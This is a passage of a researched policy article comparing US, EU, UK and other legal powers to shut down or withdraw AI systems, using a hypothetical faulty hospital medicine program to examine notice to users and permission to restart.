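The bill has made little visible progress. In October, Perez reported that it was with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection and that Moran was its only cosponsor. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it among recent proposals, alongside a Senate bill (S. 5417), a House bill from Representative Kean, and a September executive order on AI kill switches from California's governor. If both chambers don't pass H.R. 9917 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

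### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act lets the people using a high-risk system be the first to stop it. Under Article 14, the maker must build in a stop button or similar control for the operator's staff. Under Article 26, an operator that has reason to think the system is dangerous, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its own use and inform the maker and the national regulator. No public authority can order anyone to press the button.

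This resembles the view that the operator should control the off switch on site, and it has the same weakness, since one hospital may see too few errors to act. Perez adds that the hospital is supposed to judge the system against instructions the maker writes, and that the Act gives the hospital no independent way to discover a fault.

The maker has its own duty to correct a dangerous system, if necessary by disabling or recalling it, and to tell the operators. It must report serious incidents to the regulator, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. If it doesn't correct the problem, the regulator can step in.

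Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind on which other companies build their products, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The order would apply to the model's availability on the market, not to any one hospital's system, but withdrawing the model could also stop the medicine program if it ran on that model.

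Responsibility can also move away from the company able to act. Under the Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes over the maker's duties. Suppose a hospital group heavily adapts the medicine program and shares it among its hospitals. The group may then become the legal provider, with a duty to correct dangerous faults, while the original developer still runs the servers. The developer would owe the group some technical help, but Perez points out that the law ties this help to certifying the system, not to stopping it.

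### Britain's refusal

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called on the British government in September 2026 to take emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. The government refused within days. According to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026), the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The reason, according to a BBC account relayed in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

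That is a good answer to worries about an AI attacking Britain from a foreign data centre. It is less convincing for a faulty program in British hospitals, because a block inside the country would stop the harm there. But the block would also take the program away from every hospital at once, so the government would need the fallbacks ready first.

The refusal leaves Britain with no emergency power of its own over American models, but an American order can remove them from British users, as the June order did. A British shutdown power wouldn't prevent that. The other part of the problem in Kelly's headline is British firms' reliance on foreign technology. Reducing that reliance would do more for a hospital that fears losing its system than giving a second government the power to shut it down.

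The government sought a different power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October. The amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Secondary legislation would set out the details later. Inspecting a foreign company would at least give Britain evidence to show the government that can order a shutdown.

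### Seven binding rules in forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding rule on stopping AI in only seven. They are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, and a Californian law that requires a developer to cancel a customer's licence if the customer removes the tool that labels AI-made content. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws deal with stopping a system that is already running. The other four let someone suspend a service or end a particular use of it.

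The count makes the gap look slightly wider than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and these laws mostly concern users in distress. Without them, the figure is seven in 27. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, can suspend a driverless car's authorisation if the car isn't in a safe condition. Robotaxis and medical devices therefore face more rules on stopping them than the survey suggests. A general-purpose model that a hospital uses over the internet may face almost none.

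| Rule | Who can require a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | On a security concern that the letter did not specify |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After one of four kinds of incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Nobody outside; the operator must suspend its own use | When it has reason to think the system is dangerous |
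| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When it decides to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model |
| South Korea, informatization law | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, AI law | The competent state agency; developers must also act themselves | After a serious incident |

South Korea's rule is unusual because it covers harm that hasn't happened yet, and because the recipient of a shutdown request may refuse it for "good cause". A hospital might do so if a shutdown would endanger its patients. But so many agencies can make the request that Perez doubts the rule would work in an emergency.

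American states have focused on reporting. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, and to disclose them to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither state's law gives that authority the power to stop the system. In a Lawfare article that Perez cites, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena warn that such reports may reach officials who can do little about them.

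### Who decides, and on what evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power over dangerous models days before the June letter arrived. Rozenshtein quotes two of his conditions: the government should be able to block a model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", and there should be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic added that the process should be set out in law and be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

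The AI Kill Switch Act would meet some of these conditions. It names the person who decides, lists the triggers, allows a court to review the order, and requires a report to Congress. It doesn't require an outside assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but all three work for the same president, so the consultation would be weak protection against favouritism.

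Amodei was writing about blocking a model's deployment. If the government blocks a model before release, nobody loses a service they rely on. Withdrawing a model after a year of use can leave a hospital ward without its medicine lists, so withdrawal should require stronger evidence, or at least a check on who depends on the model.

The industry's own proposal also leaves out the harm a shutdown would cause. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, but all four scores measure the danger of leaving the model on. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model would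 also need to know which hospitals and utilities use it and how long they can manage without it.

Whoever decides on a shutdown will also need evidence from someone other than the developer. Perez found that nearly all the existing rules rely on information from the company that developed the system. Aviation regulators depend on manufacturers too, but airlines employ their own engineers, and independent investigators examine crashes. A hospital can't inspect a model the way an airline can inspect a plane.

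### Carrying out the order

Even a well-founded order has to reach the right machines. Colgan and colleagues argue that current American proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials should first work out where the incident is coming from, what action would end it with the least disruption, who controls the means to take that action, and how to confirm that it worked.

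A shutdown may require several companies to act together. In 2008 a computer worm called Conficker began spreading around the world, and security firms, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because members would have left. Perez wants the law to require a shutdown plan before a system goes into use. The plan would bind every company needed to stop the system, which for the medicine program would include the developer, its cloud company and the firm that connects the program to the hospital's records.

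### Notice to hospitals, and permission to restart

The draft bill would require a company that received an order to tell its users as far as practicable, and to explain how the order might affect them. It sets no minimum notice, and in an emergency there may be no time for any. It also doesn't require the company to give the reason for the order, and ward staff need that reason to judge whether they can trust their last printed lists.

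A Chinese regulation on companion chatbots requires providers to notify users before a service ends. An American law could go further for hospitals and utilities. Developers could keep a current list of these customers, and the Secretary could be required to check it before signing an order. The customers could then get a phone call explaining the reason for the order and, if the danger allowed, a few hours' delay.

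The rules are least detailed on how a shutdown ends. Perez found no law that specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart, or on what evidence. The draft bill would require the developer to preserve the model and its records, which would make a restart possible. But it sets no end date for a shutdown order and no test that the repaired system must pass.

Suppose the missing decimal points had killed ten people and the Secretary ordered the program shut off on Monday. If the developer finished repairing it on Thursday, the 48-hour deadline for a petition would already have passed. The developer could still go to court or write to the department, but the department would have no deadline for replying.
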